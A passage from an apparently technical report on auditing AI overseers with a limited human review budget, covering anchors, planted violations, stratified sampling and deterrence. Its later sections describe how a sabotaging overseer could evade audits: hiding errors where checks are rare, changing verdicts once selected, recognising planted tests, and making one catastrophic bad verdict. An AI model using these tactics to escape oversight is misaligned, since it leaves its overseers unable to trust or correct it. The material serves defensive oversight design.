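Li recommends random paired audits instead. The auditor draws tasks at random, gets a trusted result for both the old and the new agent on each task, and averages the differences. This works no matter how the judge's errors depend on the agent, because the trusted results come from the new agent's own work. But it can require many pairs. If the two agents' results differ on a quarter of the tasks, detecting a five-point difference in their success on future tasks takes about 780 pairs. Using the AI judge's verdicts as well does little to reduce the number of trusted results needed. With 80 pairs,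 the verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%.

Sometimes the judge and the trusted result measure different things. In a customer-service test, GPT-6 Sol rated one agent 17.8 points higher than another, but the benchmark rated the same agent nine points lower. The agent that GPT-6 Sol rated lower often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the benchmark's scoring did not penalise. An organisation has to decide which standard it wants before it can call either result wrong.

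*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also has a single author, its data and code are private, and AI tools did much of the work. Its trusted results for code come from software tests, which can reject good repairs. A separate AI reviewer checked a sample of repairs that failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. Correcting for such disputes barely weakened the link between an agent's ability and false acceptance, but no person has yet checked the repairs.

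Anchors and random audits are most useful together, because each helps to explain the other's results.

| Verdicts on anchors | Errors in random audits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No change large enough for either check to detect |
| Changed | More frequent | The overseer changed, though the cases may have changed too |
| Steady | More frequent | The cases or the reviewers' standards changed, or the overseer changed on a kind of case missing from the anchors |
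| Changed | Steady | The overseer changed, but the audits have not found an effect on current cases |

A team can check whether the reviewers' standards have changed by mixing old anchors into ordinary audits and having the reviewers label them again without seeing the earlier labels. If the reviewers now flag anchors they once passed, their standards have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used unchanged AI models similarly, estimating each month's shift in voters' standards from other pairs of models. Subtracting that shift reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

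### Planted violations

An anchor set needs enough violations to show what the overseer misses, and random sampling supplies very few. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests collecting about 100 known violations to test AI scanners that search records of agents' work. With 100, reviewers can measure the share of violations a scanner catches to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true share is near 85%. If 1.9% of cases are violations, reviewers would have to label about 5,300 random cases to find 100, which would take more than ten weeks of the audit budget in the running example. If only one case in 10,000 is a violation, they would have to label a million.

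Confirmed flags are an easy source of cases with known answers, with 1,800 a week in the example. They can show that the overseer has stopped catching something it used to catch, but they include nothing it missed from the beginning.

The alternative is to plant violations. Someone writes a case that breaks a known rule, or inserts a violation into a harmless record, and submits it to the overseer alongside real cases. Every planted violation that the overseer passes is a false pass that nobody had to search for. The team has to mark the plants in its own records so that no one acts on them or counts them as real misbehaviour.

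Planted cases are most useful for testing rare and dangerous types of violation, though only types that somebody has thought of. Suppose an update leaves the overseer unable to recognise commands that delete backups, and agents issue two such commands a week. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, reviewers would see one about every 100 weeks. One planted case of that type each day would reveal the failure on the first day.

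A high score on planted cases doesn't prove that the overseer catches real violations equally well. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), which presents a tool for finding poor practices in software that uses language models, faced this problem with two practices that were too rare to measure in a random sample of files. The study checked the tool's warnings by hand and wrote test cases, including harmless code that resembled the bad practice, but did not claim that the tool would find most real instances.

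Small differences in how a planted case is built can greatly change the result. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave two AI auditors tasks with known defects. They found 85% and 88% of the violations in tasks with a single defect, but only 30% and 32% of the target violations in tasks with two. Naming the broken rule in the instructions raised the latter rates to 83% and 93%. An overseer tested on cases with one obvious fault each could therefore score far better than it would on real cases with several. An overseer might also recognise a planted case as a test, which is covered later under evasion.

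### Keeping the anchors current

Artificial anchors can also exaggerate a change. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Gemma judge with a newer version, the new version appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, half of which they had chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that an overseer has changed than for measuring how much the change matters for real cases.

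Anchors become less representative with age. An anchor set from a year ago may contain no cases involving the tools agents use now, so the overseer could fail on those tools while its anchor results stay the same. The labels can become outdated too. If the organisation decides that agents may no longer delete old branches without asking, an overseer that applies the new rule correctly will disagree with the old labels.

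Each week, people rate about 300 texts, which Netflix adds to its collection of test cases. Kong and colleagues draw more of these texts from newly added titles, where they expect drift to appear first. The collection began with about 900 texts, 54% of them failures, although failures are much rarer in practice. Writing experts created some of the texts with a known fault, and others were borderline cases that a language model wrote and people rated. When the experts revise the guidelines, the change applies to both the human raters and the AI judge, so their ratings stay comparable with each other but not with those from earlier weeks.

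In a five-week trial, the judge never fell far enough below the human raters to raise an alarm, so Netflix has not yet had to retune it in live use. Netflix also tunes the judge's instructions on the collected texts. This does not harm the drift check, because the check uses each week's new texts before anyone tunes on them. A permanent anchor set would have to stay out of the tuning, because an overseer tuned on the anchors could do well on them and badly elsewhere.

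Yitao Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically but doesn't say how often. If a team replaced them all at once, it could no longer compare new results with earlier ones. It can instead replace a few at a time and have the current overseer judge the old and new anchors on the same day, which gives the new ones a baseline. The weekly audits provide plenty of recent harmless cases for this but only nine or ten violations a week, nearly all of which the overseer caught, so people still have to write most of the difficult cases.

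## Which verdicts should a limited number of human checks go to?

To catch as many bad verdicts as possible with 500 checks a week, reviewers should check the verdicts most likely to be wrong. But to measure the overall error rate, they need to use most of their checks on passes, which are nearly always right but so numerous that even a small error rate among them affects the total.

### Flags, passes or both

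Suppose the overseer in the running example errs more than usual, getting 30% of its 2,000 flags and 0.2% of its 98,000 passes wrong. That makes 600 false flags and 196 false passes, or 0.8% of all verdicts. The table compares three ways to allocate the 500 labels. The margin of error is for an estimate of the overall error rate that weights flags and passes by how many there are of each.

| Policy | Labels on flags | Labels on passes | Bad verdicts found, on average | Chance of finding a false pass | Margin of error (95%) |
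|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 500 | 0 | 150 | 0% | No estimate possible |
| Uniform sample | 10 | 490 | 4 | 63% | 0.69 points |
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 76 | 39% | 0.55 points |

People find by far the most bad verdicts when they check only flags. If they correct the ones they find, the week's total of bad verdicts falls from 796 to about 646, whereas checking a uniform sample lowers it by only four.

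But reviewers who check only flags learn nothing about false passes. An overseer that raised the same flags but missed 5,000 violations instead of 196 would get the same audit results, even if reviewers checked all 2,000 flags.

Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their operators, generally assumes a fixed budget of human audits, usually spent on the most suspicious outputs. This works well for catching errors, but the most likely errors are not always the most harmful. In the example, a label on a flag is 150 times as likely to find an error as a label on a pass. If a false pass does more than 150 times as much harm as a false flag, labeling a randomly chosen pass prevents more harm on average. Wrongly approving a database deletion could easily be more than 150 times as harmful as a false flag.

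### Neyman allocation

A better split exists for measuring the overall error rate. The variance of the estimate is

(W₁ × σ₁)² / n₁ + (W₂ × σ₂)² / n₂

where 1 stands for flags and 2 for passes, W is the group's share of all verdicts, n is the number of labels spent on it, and σ is the standard deviation of a single audit result, √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p.

One more label on flags lowers the variance by about (W₁ × σ₁ / n₁)², and one more on passes by about (W₂ × σ₂ / n₂)². If these reductions differ, moving a label to the group with the larger one makes the estimate more precise. The best split therefore makes them equal, which means that n must be proportional to W × σ in each group. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934, and statisticians call it Neyman allocation. Using the number of verdicts in each group instead of its share gives

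flags: 2,000 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 917

passes: 98,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 4,380

labels on flags: 500 × 917 / (917 + 4,380) ≈ 87

The other 413 labels go to passes. The margin of error is now 0.46 points, and a uniform sample would need about 1,100 labels to match it. Flags get 17% of the labels although they make up only 2% of the verdicts, because their results vary much more than those of passes.

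The rule requires error rates that are unknown in advance, but a rough guess from earlier audits works almost as well as the true rates. A team that wrongly believed only 0.1% of passes were false would put 114 labels on flags instead of 87, and would need about 2% more labels to reach the same precision.

What the team wants to measure matters more. If the team counts each false pass as ten times as serious as a false flag and wants to estimate the total harm, σ for passes becomes ten times as large. The best split is then 10 labels on flags and 490 on passes, which is also the split a uniform sample would give. If only the rate of false passes matters, all 500 labels should go to passes.

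The margin of 0.46 points is useful for planning but unreliable for reporting one week's result, because in 44% of weeks the 413 labels on passes reveal no false passes. The team should use an exact interval for the passes or combine data from several weeks.

### Correcting for unequal chances

When reviewers check flags at a higher rate than passes, the share of errors in their sample no longer estimates the overseer's error rate. Suppose each flag has a 1 in 20 chance of an audit and each pass a 1 in 245 chance, which gives about 100 audits of flags and 400 of passes. The reviewers find 30 false flags and one false pass. Dividing 31 by 500 gives an error rate of 6.2%, about seven times too high.

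Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each error by its chance of selection. A false flag in the sample counts as 20 and a false pass as 245:

30 × 20 + 1 × 245 = 845 bad verdicts, or 0.85%

The true number is 796. A false pass with a 1 in 245 chance of selection counts as 245 if it is sampled and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average for any selection chances, as long as none is zero and the team records each one before anyone sees the label.

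Some verdicts may have a 100% chance of being checked. Suppose a fixed rule picks out the 100 most suspicious passes each week, and reviewers check all of them plus a random sample of 400 from the remaining verdicts. Any error among the 100 counts once in the estimated total number of errors. The team can then use the same 500 labels to find errors and measure their rate.

### A minimum chance for every verdict

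If a verdict has no chance of being selected for a check, no weighting can make up for its absence. A very small chance is nearly as bad. Suppose a team trusts the overseer's confidence score so much that it checks only one of the 49,000 most confident passes each week, and 40 of these passes are false. The estimate is correct on average over the long run, but it is no help in any particular week. In almost every week it leaves out all 40 false passes. About once in 24 years the reviewers find one, and that week's estimate jumps by 49,000 false passes.

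A probability floor, the minimum chance of being checked that every verdict gets, prevents such jumps. With a floor of 0.25%, half the average sampling rate in the running example, no error can count as more than 400. But about 122 labels a week then go to the 49,000 confident passes.

The floor also limits how long drift can go unnoticed. If errors rise only among the confident passes, detection takes about twice as long with a floor of 0.25% as with a uniform rate of 0.5%. With only one audit of these passes a week, it would take about 245 times as long as with the uniform rate. The floor matters even more if an overseer deliberately puts its errors where audits are rare, as the next section explains.

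### Choosing case by case

A team may know more about each case than whether it was flagged or passed. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) developed a method that collects human labels mainly where an AI model is uncertain and uses the model's predictions elsewhere. The method then corrects the result with inverse-probability weights.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* applies Neyman's rule to individual cases, in a method called AAELI:

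chance of an audit = σ / τ, but never below the floor or above 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the human label given everything known before the audit, including the verdicts of several cheap AI judges. The constant τ keeps the average chance of a human check within the budget. For a yes/no label, σ is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.1 when one answer has a 1% chance, so the first case is about five times as likely to be checked as the second.

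AAELI has to learn σ from its own audits. It samples uniformly until it has at least 30 labels, then trains a model to predict the human label and how much that label varies. It updates the model every 50 cases. The floor is 5% in most tests and 2.5% when the budget is 5% of cases. The overseer in the running example has a budget of 0.5%, so its floor would have to be far lower, and its weights far larger, than any in those tests.

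In the main test on real data, AAELI estimated how often a DeepSeek model picked the answer that people preferred in 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The true figure was about 62%, and the budget allowed human labels for 20% of cases. AAELI needed about 870 labels to narrow its confidence sequence to a width of ten percentage points, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. AAELI also saved 15% of the labels on a set of political news articles and 17% on a set of headlines that included misinformation.

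*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers the best alternative to sampling by uncertainty alone. It proposes estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and mixing uncertainty-driven and uniform sampling accordingly. If the scores are poor, uncertainty-driven sampling leads reviewers to label the wrong cases, and the few errors they find elsewhere carry large weights. In an example about a presidential candidate's approval rate, uncertainty-driven sampling gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling.

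Most of AAELI's advantage appears to come from how it uses the labels rather than from which cases it chooses. In simulations where every method audited at random, AAELI needed 36% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting AI verdicts. Choosing cases with AAELI's own audit rule instead of at random saved only about another 10%, even though the simulated conditions favoured targeted audits, with a fifth of the cases much harder to predict than the others.

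The signal used to choose cases also mattered. Auditing cases where the AI judges were undecided did about as well as random auditing, and auditing cases where they disagreed did markedly worse. Under Neyman's rule, checks should go to cases where the human label is hard to predict, and an AI judge's uncertainty may be a poor guide to which cases those are.

Like the simpler confidence sequences described earlier, AAELI assumes that nothing changes while the labels come in. It also assumes that human labels contain no errors.

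Managers also have to plan for uneven workloads, because a rule that gives each verdict its own chance of selection fixes only the average number of audits. With an average of 500 a week, weekly totals would typically differ from it by about 20, and by more if the number of suspicious cases also varies. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, a theoretical study that is not about AI, examines how much audit capacity an organisation must reserve when warning signs can trigger audits. It finds that when there are many inspectees, a form of simple random sampling with a limit requires only slightly more reserved capacity than the best possible rule.

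### When a fixed rate does as well

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether uncertainty-driven sampling is worth using. They started from the public code for *Active Statistical Inference*, which mixes uncertainty-driven sampling with a fixed rate in equal parts. On the same post-election survey, a fixed rate alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the mixture. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the fixed rate was about as good as the mixture and often better.

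Their mathematical result is narrower than these experiments might suggest, because it covers only rules that set the chance of an audit before looking at the current case, though they may use everything learned from past cases. Among such rules, the best one keeps the chance at the highest level the budget allows. The analysis assumes that cases are independent draws from an unchanging population, that the budget caps the chance of an audit for every case, and that the team can roughly estimate the AI's average squared error. This result is unsurprising under such a cap, since every additional check reduces the variance and holding checks back gains nothing.

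The theorem does not cover Neyman allocation between flags and passes, because that rule uses the current verdict. It also does not prove that uncertainty about the current case is useless. For rules that use that uncertainty, Sfyraki and Wang have only experiments. At budgets of 15% to 40% of cases, a method that quickly settles on a fixed rate gave intervals of similar width to those from the uncertainty-driven mixture.

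Both methods did better than a baseline that sampled uniformly and never retrained its AI model. One of them also sampled almost uniformly, so the improvement probably came from retraining the model on new labels rather than from choosing which cases to label.

In the AAELI simulations, uncertainty-driven sampling also did little or no better than uniform sampling when each method calculated only one interval, at the end. With a budget of 20%, the average interval width was 0.036 for uncertainty-driven sampling and 0.037 for uniform sampling. With a budget of 5%, it was 0.074 for both. AAELI's own intervals were 0.034 wide at the 20% budget and 0.070 at the 5% budget, so a better rule for choosing which verdicts to check can still help a little.

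Targeting helps more in the running example than in these datasets because the overseer's flags and passes differ so much. Adding a confidence score would help less. Suppose a score marks 5,000 passes as doubtful, including half of the 196 false passes. Neyman's rule then assigns 99 labels to flags, 75 to doubtful passes and 326 to the other passes, and the team needs 24% fewer labels than with two groups. If the score is worthless, the team needs 11% more labels with the same allocation.

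The score would be much more useful for catching errors. Labeling a doubtful pass is about ten times as likely to reveal a false pass as labeling a randomly chosen one. If reviewers used 413 labels on doubtful passes, they would find about eight false passes a week instead of fewer than one.

### Using checks to correct other verdicts

A human check usually corrects only the verdict the reviewer looked at. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct similar verdicts as well. It takes comparisons in which an AI judge has picked one of two answers as better and estimates how likely each choice is to match human judgment. It sends uncertain comparisons to people, applies what it learns from their labels to similar comparisons, and then reverses the choices that are probably wrong.

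On 2,949 comparisons of coding answers, AURA raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4's choices from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 human checks. Four standard learning methods, each using 590 checks, made the choices less accurate.

Choosing which comparisons people checked contributed little to this kind of gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA improved accuracy by 3.33 percentage points when it chose the comparisons itself and by 2.80 when it chose them at random. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which spanned two points in the GPT-5.4 test. When Zhang and colleagues left one component untrained, random selection produced a larger gain than AURA's own selection, 2.59 points compared with 1.17.

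An organisation that used such a method on live verdicts would still need to audit a random sample of the corrected verdicts to find out whether the corrections had helped.

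## Does random checking still work if the overseer is trying to avoid detection?

A uniform random sample catches deliberate errors exactly as often as accidental ones, because the chance of detection depends on the number of bad verdicts, whatever their cause. If 100 of a week's 100,000 verdicts are bad, 500 random audits have a 39% chance of including at least one, whether the errors are sabotage or honest mistakes. Confidence intervals for that week's error rate also remain valid, because their validity depends only on the sample being drawn at random.

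Results that assume steady behaviour don't hold if the overseer is trying to avoid detection. Four clean weeks say little about the fifth if the overseer can choose when to start. The detection delays for CUSUM also assume that the error rate jumps and stays high, but the overseer could keep it just above normal. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 2% to 6% takes several months on average to react to a rate of 3%, and during that time the overseer gives 1,000 extra bad verdicts a week.

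Targeted checking also becomes riskier. If a saboteur hides 40 false passes among the 49,000 confident passes that get only one check a week in the earlier example, the chance of finding one that week is 0.08%. It would be 18% with a uniform sample, and about 10% if every verdict had at least a 0.25% chance of being checked. Since the budget fixes the average chance of selection, raising it for some verdicts lowers it for others. If a saboteur knows the scheme and can place errors anywhere, only uniform sampling leaves no safer place to hide them. The overseer's own confidence score is an especially poor basis for choosing checks, because the overseer produces it.

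Even uniform sampling protects against evasion only if the overseer gives its verdict before cases are drawn for audit, nobody on its side can predict the draw, and the overseer cannot tell audited cases from the rest.

### Verdicts on record before the draw

If someone can change a verdict after learning that reviewers will check it, they can correct the 500 selected verdicts and leave the others alone. The audits then find nothing, however large the sample. Removing bad verdicts from the list before the draw has the same effect.

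A committed record makes later changes detectable. At the end of the week, the system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the full list of cases and verdicts, and sends it to someone outside the overseer's control. If anyone then changes even one verdict, the list will no longer match the hash. The hash cannot prove that the list was complete, so the organisation also needs to compare the number of cases on it with an independent count, such as the number of commands its servers received.

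The audited party should not control the amount of evidence either. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a regulated firm that exaggerates a reported share by five percentage points. When the firm based its figure on 1,000 cases, the auditor allowed about three points for chance and caught the exaggeration at the first audit. When the firm used only 100 cases, the allowance grew to nearly ten points and the same exaggeration passed every audit. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed it immediately, but would also reject honest reports from small populations.

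### A draw that nobody can predict

An overseer that knows which verdicts people will check can judge those correctly and err on the others. In another of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the firm reported in 12 rounds and the auditor typically checked four. When the firm knew which rounds would be checked, it exaggerated only in the others, and the auditor never caught it. Choosing the rounds at random didn't help if the auditor announced them in advance. A rule to audit every round after a discrepancy didn't help either, because the scheduled audits never found one.

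When the auditor kept the random schedule private, a firm that exaggerated in every round was caught in all 30 runs, and so was a firm that tried to guess the schedule. But the auditor checked four of the 12 rounds, a sampling rate of 33%, and both firms misreported in at least eight. A firm that misreported in only one round would escape detection two times in three. The simulation therefore shows why secrecy matters, but it provides little evidence about detection at a sampling rate of 0.5%.

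Basing the number of checks on recent results can make random checks partly predictable. DE-CuSum, for example, skips checks after correct verdicts, so an overseer that could see its audit results could work out when people were likely to skip a check. A team that suspects sabotage should keep those results from the overseer and continue some random checks even when recent checks have found few errors.

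A secret draw protects against the overseer, but outsiders have to trust the person who makes it. That person could avoid embarrassing cases or pass the list to someone who benefits from it. Election officials in Colorado deal with this by drawing in public. Counties first submit their electronic records of the ballots, and state officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting. They feed the digits into a published procedure that selects the ballots to check, so anyone can repeat the selection.

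The same order works for an overseer. The organisation commits to the week's verdicts and only then generates the random number, in front of witnesses or from a public source that it does not control. If it published the number earlier, the overseer would know which cases to judge carefully. If the cases are confidential, outsiders can verify which case numbers were drawn without seeing the cases. Karamuk and colleagues designed their sampling method for private data of this kind, where no single party is trusted to make the draw.

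### Audits that look like ordinary cases

If people draw the sample after the overseer has given its verdicts, the overseer can't recognise which cases will be checked. But it may recognise test cases that pass through it, such as anchors and planted violations. For example, an anchor may refer to an old software version, or a planted case may be unusually tidy.

Recognition can make a test look far better than real performance. Suppose an overseer deliberately passes 30% of real violations but misses only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the planted cases, the measured miss rate is

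0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The team would then believe that the overseer misses a third as many violations as it really does. Adding more planted cases of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Planted cases are harder to recognise if the team builds them from real records and sends them through the usual channels at ordinary times. The team can test this by asking another AI model to pick out the planted cases from a mixed batch. If that model does better than chance, the overseer probably could too. Even if it doesn't, the overseer may notice something the other model missed, so planted cases cannot replace random audits of real verdicts. If the overseer does well on planted cases but poorly on random audits, the team has reason to investigate.

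### When one bad verdict is enough

Secrecy and committed records do not raise the chance that a single bad verdict is sampled. In the running example, such a verdict has a 99.5% chance of escaping the sample, and doubling the audit budget lowers that only to 99%. If an overseer gave one bad verdict every week for a year, the chance of sampling any of them would be only 23%.

An overseer that is trying to avoid detection can deliberately misjudge one case that matters, such as by approving widely used software that has a hidden flaw, and judge everything else correctly. Its overall error rate then hardly changes. Drift rarely affects so few verdicts, because a general decline produces errors throughout the overseer's work.

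When a single bad verdict would do intolerable harm, people have to review every case of that kind. If 300 of the week's verdicts concern commands that delete customer data or change the overseer's own settings, reviewing all of them leaves 200 audits for the other 99,700, a rate of 0.2%. If 100 of those 99,700 are bad, the chance of finding at least one falls from 39% to 18%, which may be acceptable.

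A criterion outside the overseer's control, such as the type of command, must determine which cases belong to the class. If the overseer's risk rating determined it, a saboteur could rate a dangerous command as routine. People also have to finish the review before the command runs, because a review the next day would only reveal damage already done. If the class contained 20,000 cases a week instead of 300, this organisation could not review them all and would have to restrict what the agents may do.

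### The inspection game

So far we have assumed that the saboteur gives bad verdicts regardless of the chance of being caught. But the threat of an audit might also deter it. Economists study this with an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check.

Suppose the overseer gains 1 from a bad verdict but loses 20 if a check exposes it. The organisation loses 1 for each check and 100 for each undetected bad verdict. Assume a check always reveals a bad verdict in time to prevent the harm.

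| | Organisation checks | Organisation doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer judges correctly | Overseer 0, organisation −1 | Overseer 0, organisation 0 |
| Overseer gives a bad verdict | Overseer −19, organisation −1 | Overseer 1, organisation −100 |

If the organisation checks with probability q, the overseer's average payoff from a bad verdict is

gain − q × loss

A correct verdict pays 0, so the incentive disappears when

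q = gain / loss = 1/20 = 5%

The calculation changes slightly if a caught overseer also forfeits the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses that version, and its condition gives 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%, ignoring the small cost of writing a report.

In the running example, a 5% rate means 5,000 checks a week, ten times the budget. At 0.5%, the rate the budget allows, the loss would have to be at least 200 times the gain to remove the incentive. Verdicts with a larger gain require a higher rate, and if the gain is as large as the loss, only checking every case removes the incentive.

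### Why heavier penalties can mean fewer audits

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice in this game. If the organisation always checked, the overseer would judge correctly and the checks would be wasted, but if the organisation then stopped checking, the overseer would gain from bad verdicts again. In the only equilibrium, or stable combination of strategies, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

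The organisation is indifferent between checking a verdict and not checking it when a check costs as much as the harm it prevents on average. If a check costs 1 and an undetected bad verdict costs 100, this happens when 1% of verdicts are bad. The overseer is indifferent between giving a bad verdict and a good one when the organisation checks 5% of verdicts.

If the overseer's loss doubles to 40, the audit rate that keeps it indifferent falls to 2.5%, but the share of bad verdicts stays at 1% because that share depends only on the organisation's own costs. Cheaper checks would reduce the share, because the organisation would then find checking worthwhile even when fewer verdicts were bad.

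The paradox arises because the organisation decides case by case whether a check is worth its cost. If it could commit in advance to a checking rate slightly above 5%, the overseer would do better by always judging correctly. The organisation would then pay about 0.05 per case for checks, compared with an average cost of 1 per case in the equilibrium.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse audits with this kind of commitment, though they study people who may lie to obtain benefits or credit, not AI overseers. They prove that a heavier penalty never leaves the auditing body worse off. Auditing falls here too, but the reason is that fewer audits are needed to keep claimants' behaviour the same. The auditing body can lower its audit rates in proportion to the heavier penalty and save the cost of the extra audits.

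In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1, a false high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. The gain from lying is 1, so the critical audit rate for high claims is 25%. Above that rate everyone tells the truth, and below it everyone whose honest claim would be low lies. At exactly 25% these claimants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume the worst case, that they lie. An auditor should therefore stay a little above the calculated rate. If the budget covers a quarter of the claims or fewer, no audit policy can rule out the outcome in which everyone claims the higher amount.

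A commitment to random checking is hard to keep when it works, because after a year of 5,000 weekly checks that found nothing, a manager will reasonably ask why the organisation is still paying for them.

### Results with language models

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a similar game into the training of two AI models. A solver answers a question or abstains, and an auditor may challenge the answer. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. At equilibrium, the audit rate is again the gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty. But training does not generally settle at that equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training.

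In the main experiment, both models were coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The solver wrote a program and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. A hallucination was a wrong program that the solver submitted instead of abstaining. Hallucinations fell from 62% to 29% of all the solver's responses, including abstentions, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. The final rate was 52% below that of the best alternative.

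Part of the improvement came from abstaining more often. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver hallucinated 32% less than one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it also solved fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

One fixed set of rewards produced something close to the paradox. As the solver improved, the auditor earned less from looking for errors, and partway through training it left 99.7% of the programs unchallenged, including those that still had errors.

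Agarwal and colleagues also propose a hidden random review to stop an auditor from escaping blame by not flagging errors. A judge, who may be a person, examines every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The draw takes place after both models have finished, and neither is told of it beforehand. If the judge finds an error that the auditor did not flag, both models can receive a penalty. Deterrence also requires that the penalty outweigh the gain and fall more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. The coding experiment did not test this proposal, since software tests graded every program.

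The solver was guessing, not deliberately trying to get errors past the auditor, so the 52% reduction is not evidence about sabotage. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model reasons about its rewards.

Bańka and Chudziak came closer to testing deterrence. They had one copy of GPT-4.1 act as a trader who proposes deals and another as a risk manager who approves them. The trader attached up to four claims that the manager could check, such as whether the risk was within the limit. With audits on 30% of proposals, fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules, even when the trader could gain 2 from a false report and lose only 1. In a comparison of audit sizes, 0.6% of approvals were bad when audits checked one randomly chosen claim and 1.0% when they checked all four, a difference within the variation between runs.

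The study interprets this as strong deterrence, but its own formula suggests otherwise. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, audits would have to catch at least two-thirds of false reports to make lying unprofitable, and a 30% audit rate can't catch more than 30% of them. The trader was never punished in the test with one-claim checks, because those checks never found a fault. Bad approvals were below 1% even without audits, so GPT-4.1 may have had little tendency to lie in this role. The study also assumed that every check had access to the truth.

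### Can the threat of removal deter an AI?

A company can fine a contractor, but it can only retrain an AI overseer, restrict it or take it out of service. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists similar sanctions for AI agents that collude, including lower rewards, loss of access to tools and exclusion from the system.

During training, a penalty can work even if the model doesn't fear punishment, because it changes the model directly. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced this behavior, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. Once an overseer is in use, a penalty deters it only if it can anticipate the consequences and prefers to avoid them.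 An overseer with long-term aims might do both. If it hopes to influence many future verdicts, it would lose that chance by being removed, so even a low audit rate could make a small gain not worth the risk.

The same reasoning fails if the overseer has little to lose. An overseer that expects a newer model to replace it next month loses only a few weeks if caught, and one that is indifferent to retraining loses nothing. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, the formula gives a required audit rate of 200%, so even checking every decision would not deter it.

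The overseer can also be removed only once. Suppose the team reviews audits at the end of the week, and the overseer gains 20 by giving 20 bad verdicts before then. A 5% audit rate has a 64% chance of sampling at least one of them, so the average loss is 12.8. The rate that deters a single bad verdict therefore doesn't deter a batch of 20. Faster review helps because the team can remove the overseer before it collects most of the gain.

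Idowu and colleagues also raise practical objections. Investigators may not be able to tell which part of a model or its training produced the behaviour, and a developer can copy or slightly alter a model that has been sanctioned. Agents may also learn to evade detection instead of changing their behaviour, or become so cautious that they stop doing useful work. An overseer trained with heavy penalties for false passes could flag nearly everything.

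Nobody can yet measure how much an AI overseer gains from a bad verdict or loses by being removed, so an organisation has no sound way to put numbers into the formula. The 5% rate is an illustration, not a recommendation. It is safer to choose an audit rate for its chance of finding bad verdicts and treat any deterrence as a bonus. If people find sabotage, they can remove the overseer and recheck its earlier verdicts, even if the threat of removal never influenced it.

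## What happens when the human labels are themselves wrong?

The calculations so far assume every human label is correct. In practice, reviewers miss some of the overseer's bad verdicts and object to some correct ones. The misses make real errors harder to find, and the false objections can make a reliable overseer look unreliable.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Auditor sensitivity, s, is the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad verdict when shown one. A bad verdict comes to light only if the draw selects it (probability r) and the reviewer recognises it (probability s). Each one therefore escapes with probability 1 − rs, and the count formula becomes

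chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − rs)^k

With 100 bad verdicts in a week and a sampling rate of 0.5%, the chance of detection is 39% if reviewers recognise every bad verdict they audit and 22% if they recognise half. For a given number of bad verdicts, this chance depends on the product of the sampling rate, r, and the share of bad verdicts that reviewers recognise, s, so missing half of them lowers the chance of detection as much as halving the audit budget. A clean sample is also weaker evidence of a low error rate. If s is 50%, the upper bound on the error rate after 500 clean audits doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

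More audits can make up for low sensitivity only to a point. If people review every command that deletes customer data and s is 80%, each wrongly approved command still has a 20% chance of getting past them. The formula also assumes that reviewers miss errors at random. If nobody on the team understands a certain kind of software flaw, s is close to zero for that flaw, and more audits will hardly help.

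### Reviewers who object to correct verdicts

Specificity, c, is the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct verdict. Suppose 1% of verdicts are bad, s is 80% and c is 98%. In 500 audits, reviewers see five bad verdicts on average and recognise four. They also see 495 correct verdicts and wrongly object to about ten. The apparent error rate is

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%

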